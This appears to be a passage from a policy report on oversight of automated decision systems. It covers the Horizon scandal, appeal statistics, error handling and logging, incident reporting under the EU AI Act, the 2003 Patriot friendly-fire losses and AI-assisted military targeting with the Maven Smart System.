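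Override records have the same limitation as outcomes analysis. They show whether the 62 people who got loans repaid them, but not whether the other 938 would have. To find out, a bank could lend small sums to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, and accept some losses.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

People wronged by a system often have the most reason to contest it and the least access to the evidence. The gravest British example is Horizon, which did not use AI. Fujitsu built this accounting software for the Post Office. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run local branches, had to cover shortfalls in their accounts, and Horizon's screen gave them no way to dispute the figure. The Post Office, the supposed victim, prosecuted many of them itself. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) writes that courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters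 of theft, fraud or false accounting on Horizon's evidence between 1999 and 2015.

English law made their position worse. Courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. Before 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 instead required whoever relied on computer evidence to show that the machine had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing section 69 in 1997, and the Law Gazette recounts that the Post Office "got its way" when Parliament repealed it.

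To rebut the presumption, a subpostmaster needed error logs and transaction records that the Post Office and Fujitsu held. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, and had in effect made the accused prove that no money was missing. In May 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more convictions.

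The difference in resources was just as large. Lord Beamish, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending its position (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). A defendant had to find a flaw in a national computer network with whatever a defence lawyer could obtain.

All four powers failed. Subpostmasters could not override the figure, and no independent person with access to the system was both willing and authorised to challenge it. The Post Office had little incentive to veto evidence that its own prosecutions relied on. Appeals came years too late for people who had lost their homes or been imprisoned.

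### Whether to change the presumption

The presumption may not have been the main cause. BCS, the professional body for computing in Britain, quotes the Ministry of Justice's view that the injustice came from "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence", which a different presumption would not have prevented. A prosecution brought while section 69 was still in force lends this some support. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish said in February 2026 that the Post Office had prosecuted a postmistress in 1998 and that her conviction had only just been overturned. Section 69 was also fairly easy to satisfy. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's word that the shop's tills had been working.

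Even so, the presumption determines which side is harmed by missing evidence. An incomplete error log weakens the prosecution's case if the prosecution has to show that the system is reliable, but helps to convict the accused if she has to show that it is unreliable. Reversing the presumption would therefore give prosecutors a reason to look for faults. It would have to come with access to the records, though, or a confident witness from the software company could satisfy the court as easily as the store detective did.

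Peers tried to use the Victims and Courts Bill to change the law. Baroness Chakrabarti first proposed bringing back section 69. In March 2026 she offered a narrower clause that would let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew both proposals. According to Parallel Parliament, it seemed to Lord Arbuthnot that the minister preferred to act through the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Arbuthnot also read out the minister's summary of foreign law, in which France, Germany and India are stricter about such evidence, and observed that those countries' criminal courts had continued to function.

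The rules have changed slowly. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes them, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). It also noted the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. According to the committee's *1 May 2026 agenda*, the draft was meant only to encourage compliance with existing conditions for hearsay evidence. The *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee made in June and which took effect mainly in October, leave the part on hearsay unchanged. They did not remove the presumption, and the draft would not have removed it either.

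The committee's worry is a fair objection to section 69, because almost every trial now includes phone records, card payments or camera footage, but a weak one to Chakrabarti's second clause, which required proof only where somebody had a reasonable challenge. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, proposes another way to limit the burden. It would put the onus on the prosecution, but apply the most scrutiny to complex probabilistic systems and less to regulated devices that follow fixed rules. A breathalyser would need far less proof than a face recognition match. That seems the better model for opaque systems, because a defendant has almost no chance of finding their errors alone.

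American courts face a similar question. A proposed federal rule, Rule 707, would hold machine-generated evidence to roughly the standard that applies to expert witnesses. In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended no action for now and planned further study.

### What appeal rates can and cannot show

A low appeal rate is weak evidence that an automated system decides well, although organisations sometimes cite it in a system's defence. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that private American insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme, which mostly serves people over 65, refused or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of those refusals, and the insurers at least partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals under appeal. The figures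 cover decisions by people as well as by software.

Multiplying the two percentages shows that appeals overturned 9.6% of all refusals and upheld 2.1%. Nobody appealed the other 88.3%. The share of refusals that were wrong could therefore range from about one in ten, if all the unappealed refusals were correct, to nearly all, if none were. It is presumably somewhere between, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Some appeals may also have succeeded because the doctor later supplied a missing document, in which case the first decision was reasonable on the information available.

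Figures for a single algorithm are rarer and more disputed. A 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, concerns software that predicts how long a patient will need nursing care. The patients' families allege that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The company denies that the software makes coverage decisions. If the families are right, very few patients challenged their refusals even though most of the refusals reviewed on appeal were wrong.

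People may not appeal a wrong decision because they are ill, cannot pay a lawyer, or do not know that software played any part. Some never learn of the decision. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. Claimants had ten days to answer a questionnaire, which the agency often sent to online accounts they no longer checked, and the system could treat a failure to reply as fraud. The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made with no human involvement and found that 93% were wrong.

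Even people with a great deal to lose may give up challenging a system. Some subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft and a likely prison sentence, and a guilty plea looks like proof that the computer was right. The right to an explanation helps only people who know they can ask for one and have the strength to use it.

An organisation that wants to know its error rate has to examine decisions that nobody contested. An insurer could pick 400 unappealed refusals at random and have doctors who don't know the outcome decide each case afresh. If the doctors would have approved 60, probably between 12% and 19% of all unappealed refusals were wrong. For an insurer with 100,000 such refusals a year, that would mean probably at least 12,000 patients went without treatment they should have had, and somebody would have to reopen their cases.

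## Error handling: from one wrong output to a corrected system

An insurer that finds thousands of wrong refusals has to reopen those cases, find out what went wrong and keep the software from refusing other patients for the same reason. *Error handling* is the procedure for detecting a mistake, containing it, tracing its cause, repairing the harm and correcting the system.

### Wrong outputs, wrong decisions and harmful outcomes

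Things can go wrong at three points, and each kind of failure can happen without the others. A *wrong output* misstates the facts of a case. A *wrong decision* is one that the organisation should not have made on the evidence it had or could easily have obtained. A *harmful outcome* is damage to somebody's health, finances, liberty or rights.

| What went wrong | What happened | Why the rest went right |
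|---|---|---|
| Only the output | The tool clears a scan that shows a bleed | The radiologist sees the bleed and the patient gets treatment in time |
| Only the decision | The radiologist dismisses a correct flag without looking at the scan | A colleague re-reads the scan 20 minutes later, before the delay does any damage |
| Only the outcome | The patient dies during surgery | The flag was correct and surgery was the best option, but it carried a risk |

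A hospital that investigates only deaths would study the last case and miss the other two, which show more about how the next avoidable death might happen.

A bad outcome also doesn't prove that a probability was wrong. If the triage network gives 100 patients a 4% risk each, about four of them should need intensive care. The 58-year-old woman with the aching jaw could be one of the four. To show that her score was wrong, somebody has to find a fault behind it, such as a false heart rate, or show that the network underestimates the risk for patients like her.

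Some apparent errors are reasonable disagreements. Two good radiologists may read the same faint shadow differently. An output is clearly an error if it conflicts with a known fact, a rule or a later test result. If none of these settles it, the hospital could have ten radiologists read the scan without seeing the tool's output or one another's answers. If nine see a bleed, the tool almost certainly missed one. If five do, retraining the tool to agree with whoever complained would replace one defensible opinion with another. A loan officer who thinks the bank should accept riskier borrowers disagrees with the bank's lending policy, and the model may be working as intended.

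### From a nurse's report to a corrected system

Suppose the woman with the 4% score is having a heart attack and waits two hours. In this invented case, the hospital takes eight steps.

1. It detects the problem. The nurse reports that a patient with a low score was seriously ill, and the clinical safety officer looks into it that night.
2. It contains the problem before anyone knows the cause. Nurses stop using low scores as a reason to make patients wait and go back to the paper triage rules.
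3. It preserves the record. Staff copy the logs, and the vendor postpones an update that would overwrite the current version of the network.
4. It traces the cause. The network received a heart rate of 72, while the monitor beside the bed showed 118. Since a software update on 3 March, the connection between them has sometimes sent a reading from the patient's previous visit.
5. It finds the other affected cases. The logs show 640 patients with an old heart rate. When staff rerun the network with the correct readings, 38 of them rise above the 30% cut-off for seeing a doctor at once.
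6. It notifies people and repairs what it can. Doctors call the 38, starting with those the hospital sent home, explain what happened and offer an examination.
7. It corrects the system. Engineers repair the connection, then test it on the 640 cases and on a sample of unaffected ones, in case the repair has broken something else.
8. It decides whether to resume. For two weeks the network runs without showing nurses its scores, and the safety officer compares them with what happens to the patients.

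Australia's Robodebt scheme failed at the fifth step, because the tribunal's rulings helped only the people who had appealed. When an organisation corrects only the cases people complain about, the other people harmed by the same error get no remedy.

The hospital's governance committee should take the last step, because the vendor and the department's manager both gain from a quick restart.

### Tracing a cause when nobody can read the model

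An engineer who suspected the two-line triage formula could read it and find the faulty term. With a network she has to experiment.

She first replays the case by giving the same version of the network the same inputs. If it returns 4% again, she can check whether the inputs were accurate. If it returns a different score, either the hospital was running another version that night or something altered the score before it reached the screen.

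Next she varies the inputs. Changing the heart rate from 72 to 118 raises the score from 4% to 34%, while changes to most other inputs hardly affect it. This works well when a single input causes the error. If a combination causes it, there are many more possibilities to test, since 40 inputs make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, so she would start with combinations that a doctor finds suspicious.

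She also compares similar cases. Suppose the hospital has records of 200 earlier female patients with nausea, jaw pain and a correctly recorded heart rate. The network's scores implied that 12 of them would need intensive care, but 30 did. That gap is far too large for chance, so the network has another weakness, unrelated to the heart-rate readings, which an engineer who stopped at the first fault would have missed.

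These experiments show which changes alter the score, but not why the network responds as it does. That is enough to repair a data connection. The weakness with women's symptoms is harder to fix because no single parameter causes it. The vendor could retrain the network on more women with these symptoms, but retraining may change every parameter, so the hospital would have to validate the result as if it were a new product. Until then, a rule outside the network would protect patients, such as having nurses order an ECG for every woman with nausea and jaw pain, whatever her score.

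Errors in language models can be hard to reproduce because the software usually picks each word partly at random. The same request can produce a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. If an error appears in 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance that it won't appear in five reruns, and an investigator needs 29 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it. Rerunning the request is impossible if the vendor has withdrawn the version that made the mistake, so the buyer's contract should guarantee access to old versions.

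### What a log must hold

None of these experiments is possible unless the hospital recorded the right things at the time.

| What to record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether a rerun uses the same model |
| Each input as the model received it, with the date of the data | Whether the data was wrong or out of date |
| The output as the screen showed it, with any warnings | What the operator knew |
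| When the operator opened the output and when she decided | Whether she had time to check it |
| Her decision and her reason | Whether she followed or overrode the output, and why |
| What happened to the patient later | Whether the output was right |

The date of the data is easy to leave out of a record, but in the triage case it would have exposed the fault immediately, because the heart rate was months old. Records for AI agents need additional entries because agents act as well as advise. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend recording, for every action, the evidence the agent used, the signs of uncertainty at the time and the rule that authorised the action.

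Detailed logs contain sensitive patient data, and managers can use them to time staff. Nurses who expect trouble over short review times may simply leave the screen open for longer. A hospital can reduce both problems by allowing access to the logs only for audits and investigations.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but for most of them it does not list what each entry must contain. Logs from remote biometric identification systems, however, must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The European Union's amending regulation postpones these duties, along with those on human oversight, to December 2027 or August 2028.

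The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short for a bank whose borrowers typically default in their second year, because the bank could no longer reconstruct their scores when the losses appeared. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* notes that deployers must also keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, which for a lender arguably means the life of the loan. It adds that many mid-sized companies have a retention policy but cannot prove that it covers their AI systems, or that anybody knows how to retrieve the records.

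### Rules for suspending a system

When a tool starts to fail, switching it off immediately lengthens the queue, while the harm from leaving it on is uncertain, so staff tend to wait for more evidence. The hospital can remove some of this pressure by writing a rule in advance that sets a threshold for switching the tool off, who must do it, and how staff will work without it.

Choosing the threshold involves a trade-off. Suppose a CT tool missed 10% of bleeds in validation and the hospital treats 50 patients with bleeds a month. The hospital would then expect about five misses a month. The table shows how two thresholds would perform.

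| Monthly threshold | Chance of a false alarm if the tool still misses 10% | Chance of an alarm if it now misses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more misses | 2.5% | 56% |
| 12 or more misses | 0.3% | 29% |

The higher threshold would almost never stop a tool that was working normally, but a tool whose miss rate had doubled would usually stay below it for the month. The hospital could use both thresholds, with a second radiologist reading every scan the tool clears once it reaches ten misses, and the tool being switched off at 12. Partial measures like the second reading matter because suspending the tool can also harm patients, if it catches bleeds that tired radiologists miss.

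Some events should stop a system even if they happen only once, such as a replayed case that returns a different output for no known reason. The rule also has to set conditions for restarting the system, or a suspension may end just because someone is impatient.

### Detecting drift when the truth arrives late

*Drift* is a change in a system's performance as its data or surroundings become different from those it learned from. The hospital can count missed bleeds because it usually learns within days whether a patient had a bleed. A bank may wait two years to see who defaults, and an agency that refuses somebody a benefit may never find out whether it should have paid.

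In the meantime, they can watch for indirect signs. If the triage network normally sends 12% of patients straight to a doctor, a hospital with 700 arrivals a week should expect to see about 84. A week with 120 would be very unlikely by chance. The network might have drifted, or it might be working well during an influenza outbreak, so the number is only a reason to investigate.

Early outcomes can stand in for late ones. A borrower who will default in two years often misses a payment in the first few months. If no outcome ever shows whether a decision was right, experts can review a random sample of decisions, as with the insurer's unappealed refusals. If they find no errors in 300 cases, the true error rate is probably below 1%.

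An organisation can also rerun a fixed set of old cases every week. A network like the triage model should give identical scores each time, so any difference shows that somebody has changed the software. This check would catch an update that the vendor forgot to announce, but it would not detect changes in the outside world.

Drift is hardest to detect when the inputs still look normal. Suppose a new strain of a virus makes a moderate fever more dangerous. Patients arrive with the same temperatures and get the same scores, but more of them die. No check on inputs or scores could detect this, so the hospital needs data on patient outcomes, or doctors who notice that patients with low scores keep getting worse.

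### Reporting serious incidents

A fault that causes one death in each of 20 hospitals may look like bad luck at each one. Reporting schemes exist so that somebody can see all 20 deaths together.

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authorities. A serious incident means death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a likely link between the system and the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets out the final deadlines, which are counted from the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident.

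| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This rule is sensible, though it goes against engineers' instinct to fix the system before investigating. The rule does not prevent a hospital from switching the system off.

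It is unclear when the provider's duty to report incidents begins. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, and the amending regulation did not postpone the chapter that contains the article. As with the right to an explanation, though, companies can argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. The amendment did postpone the deployer's duty to tell the provider about an incident. For now, a provider may therefore have to report incidents that the Act does not require anyone to tell it about. The Commission published draft guidance in September 2025, a month after the final version was due, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* noted in 2026 that the final version had still not appeared.

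AI in medical devices mostly falls outside this scheme. Its providers report only fundamental-rights breaches under Article 73, and report other harm under the existing rules for devices. In the United States, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 1986 that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the regulator, and that serious problems were less likely to reach it than minor ones. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, so the figure does not describe today's system. But underreporting may be worse with AI, because its failures can be harder to recognise than a stopped infusion pump. When software misses a bleed, it can look as though the radiologist missed it.

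A small number of reports, like a low appeal rate, is therefore weak evidence that a system works well.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar to detect missiles and aircraft and fires interceptors at them. Nine of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the 2003 invasion of Iraq were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed allied aircraft and killed three people. Patriot classified objects using rules programmed by engineers rather than a learned model, but its crews saw little of how it reached a conclusion. The console displayed the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

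On 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The aircraft also failed to answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. Its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, and the cockpit displayed no warning of it.

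The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a nearby battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They also had no codes loaded for a second, simpler identification signal. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American inquiry found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The people who wrote those rules had largely made the wrong decision beforehand.

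Two days later an American F-16 pilot, warned that a radar had targeted him, fired at what turned out to be a Patriot battery. By then commanders had reason to doubt the system, and they had to contain the problem long before any inquiry could explain it. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who led a later study of the losses, writes in *Patriot Wars* that units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. It could still select a target, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

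On 2 April a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the crews to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so under the safeguard his order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

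The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different, official account. Central Command found that two batteries and the headquarters all mistook the aircraft for a missile, and that the headquarters then ordered the launch. Each unit's report made the others more confident, although all the reports came from the same kind of system. In Hawley's version, the radar was not tracking the jet. Electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track, and the interceptor found the F/A-18 while searching for a target with its own seeker. A reporter with a Patriot unit, quoted in the AI Incident Database, also described false missiles appearing on the screens, which makes interference plausible but does not establish what happened on 2 April.

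The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, wrote that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls. The encrypted friend-or-foe signal performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air defence systems did not share information well, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft.

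Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriot defended. If the system had mistaken even one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Validating the system only against missile attacks could not have revealed this problem.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests had shown the system misclassifying targets. Developers did not fully fix the fault, and information about it did not reach crews' training or procedures. The wrong outputs did no harm in the tests, which gave the Army a chance to learn from them safely. Officers had also lost some of the skill that might have compensated for the fault. The Army admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile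 friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had let officers' ability to follow the wider air picture atrophy.

After White's death the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its approval. That ended the losses, but it also removed much of the protection the system was there to provide, because a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission. No more missiles came. The Army later added checks on firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when crews faced situations they had not trained for.

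## Human judgement in AI-assisted military targeting

A Patriot missile crew may have a minute to judge an object flying towards it. Most air strikes begin more slowly, with a search for possible targets on the ground, and several people should check each one before anyone fires. AI can now be used at every stage of this process.

### The targeting cycle

Suppose a US drone films a walled yard on the edge of a town, and image-recognition software draws a box around a long vehicle and labels it a missile launcher. US doctrine sets out six steps for pursuing such a target: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. After the software finds the vehicle, analysts fix its position and identity, and track it. In the "target" step, staff officers choose a weapon, estimate how many civilians the blast would harm, and check whether the yard is on the *no-strike list*, a register of protected places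 such as hospitals. A military lawyer advises, and a commander approves or refuses the strike. A crew then engages the target, and analysts assess what the strike destroyed and whom it harmed.

The table shows a typical division of the work, which varies between commands.

| Step | Where AI can enter | Who reviews | A check that does not depend on the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Labels objects in drone video and satellite images | Image analyst | Watching the raw video, including vehicles without a box |
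| Fix | Combines images, radar and intercepted signals | Intelligence analysts | A new photograph, or a person who has seen the yard |
| Track | Follows the vehicle from frame to frame | Drone crew | Watching who else comes and goes |
| Target | Ranks aircraft and weapons, drafts a plan | Staff officers, lawyer, commander | A no-strike list that another office keeps up to date |
| Engage | Passes on the order, guides some weapons | Pilot or drone crew | A last look at the yard, which a ship firing cruise missiles usually does not get |
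| Assess | Sorts damage reports, drafts the next target list | Analysts | Accounts from residents and hospitals |

A check is independent only if it would not repeat an error in the software's data. This is hard to judge on a platform that combines many sources. If a map, a target file and an intelligence report all describe a yard as military, an officer may count three sources when all three copy one record from nine years ago. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, praising the Maven Smart System for replacing "eight or nine systems" with one. Staff used to move detections between those systems by hand, which was slow but gave them a chance to notice a mismatch at each transfer.

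These six steps describe *dynamic targeting*, the pursuit of targets that appear at short notice. In *deliberate targeting*, planners may spend weeks on a fixed site, such as a bunker, and put it on a list for a later attack. So a commander who approves a strike on a bunker in seconds on the first day of a war may be relying on a long and careful review. But the site may have changed since that review, as the school in Minab apparently had.

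### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out three main duties for anyone planning an attack. The United States has not ratified it but accepts that the basic duties bind its forces.

*Distinction* means attacking only fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The commander therefore has to know what is in the yard now and who uses it. Under the treaty, if attackers are in doubt about a place that normally serves civilians, such as a school or a house, they must presume that it is civilian.

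*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The commander needs to know how many people are likely to be nearby, what the weapon would do to them, and how much destroying this launcher would matter. Software can help estimate the first two, but deciding whether the harm would be excessive is a judgement with no correct answer to test it against.

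*Precautions in attack* are the steps attackers must take to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. To do this, the commander has to know the limits of the evidence, such as how old the newest photograph is and whether anyone could take another, and what the army would lose by waiting. If the street beside the yard is full at noon and empty at night, waiting until midnight may be a feasible precaution, unless the launcher is about to leave or fire.

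Correctly detecting a vehicle does not settle distinction, because somebody must still establish whether the people in it are fighters. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an article for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the US raid of October 2019 on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died. A third, who lost an arm, told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

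Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that AI makes these duties harder to fulfil in two ways. A commander who cannot see how unreliable an output is may apply the law correctly to false information. Faster fighting also leaves less time for checks, and an army that chooses to fight faster should not be able to use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping them. The second argument is convincing for a fixed building, because nothing about the target requires a decision in 20 seconds. It is much weaker for a launcher preparing to fire, because the enemy has created the time pressure.

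### Meaningful human control and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Many campaigners and some governments want the law to require *meaningful human control* over the use of force. No treaty defines the phrase. Article 36, the campaign group that popularised it, said that a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, with no other information, does not have meaningful control. DiNapoli favours the standard and cites the scholar Peter Asaro, who would require the person making the decision to be trained, well informed, accountable for it and given enough time to deliberate.

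The US standard, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials say "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. They want people to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not necessarily to control it manually throughout. This flexibility makes sense for a system like C-RAM, which shoots down incoming rockets that would land if operators had to deliberate at length.

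It is hard to show that anyone has broken a flexible standard. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for keeping the ambiguity of the 2012 version, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also notes the lack of a clear definition. An officer who approves one target every 20 seconds clearly fails Asaro's conditions, but under the directive somebody could argue that 20 seconds was appropriate.

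In practice the two standards may be closer than the debate suggests. DiNapoli thinks the US military already applies something like meaningful human control, though disjointedly, through rules at different stages of developing and using a system. Supporters of meaningful control still have to say how much information and time are enough. Either standard would be much more useful with a measurable requirement, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers must catch.

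The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also has a gap in its coverage, which matters more than its wording. It excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not extend to software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. It does cover semi-autonomous weapons that identify possible targets and point them out to an operator. The directive can therefore apply to target-identification software built into a missile battery but not to software that does the same job on an analyst's laptop. The laws of war still bind the officer using the laptop, but the directive's design and testing requirements for weapons do not cover the software.

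In mid-2026, the latest version of the directive was still the 2023 one, which The Cove, an Australian Army website, dates to 25 January 2023. It may soon change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* orders the Secretary of War (the defence secretary's current title) to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

Congress is also considering new rules. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would require systems to let people intervene or stop them, and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the systems work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.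 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes an analyst who expects proposed legislation to bring the decision-support systems used in the Iran war under some form of governance.

A possible UN treaty on autonomous weapons would leave a similar gap. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) notes that the definition discussed in November covered only systems that both select and strike a target, which leaves out target-identification tools such as Maven.

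### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main industry partner. The project's best-known product is the Maven Smart System. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes it in detail in its explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

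The system combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted communications and documents on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. A user can select one and see a ranked list of aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, compared by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same system.

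Since late 2024 the system has also included a language model, Anthropic's Claude. According to Klare, commanders can use it to list targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations, in order of importance. After a strike, it can draft a new list from the damage reports within minutes. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic in a dispute over limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Another company's model will have to take over these tasks, and test results for the system with Claude may not hold for the system with the new model.

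In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before the system existed. The White House says US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) reports a similar pace of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. These public totals do not show how many of the targets Maven proposed, or how many of its proposals officers rejected.

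Published accuracy figures are few and mostly old:

- In December 2017, a week after combat trials began, an early model identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.
- Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) gives a much worse figure for the first generation of models. Bot Mutiny reports it as below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%.
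- In 2024, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. The Kyiv Independent took these figures from Bloomberg.
- In March 2026, Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reported that accuracy can drop below 30% in desert terrain, without dating the measurement.

For the Iran war there is no comparable figure. Al-Monitor reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed.

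The old figures may not apply to the current system, because image recognition has improved greatly. They also leave out the share of yellow boxes that are wrong, which can be high when real targets are rare, as with the CT tool's flags. If a model finds four of the five missile launchers among 1,000 vehicles and mistakes 20 other vehicles for launchers, it classifies almost 98% of the vehicles correctly, but 20 of its 24 boxes are wrong. The figures also do not show how many recommended targets were unlawful.

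### Maven's introduction in Somalia

In November 2026 Airwars and the news site The Intercept published the first attempt to compare civilian harm before and after Maven arrived in a conflict. According to Manson, the US military introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared the strikes that Airwars had attributed to US forces in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The table gives the figures as summarised in Bot Mutiny, along with the deaths per strike calculated from them.

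| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the 153 strikes in the later period would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore explains 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect a higher average toll per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily be due to chance, because there were so few strikes in the earlier period.

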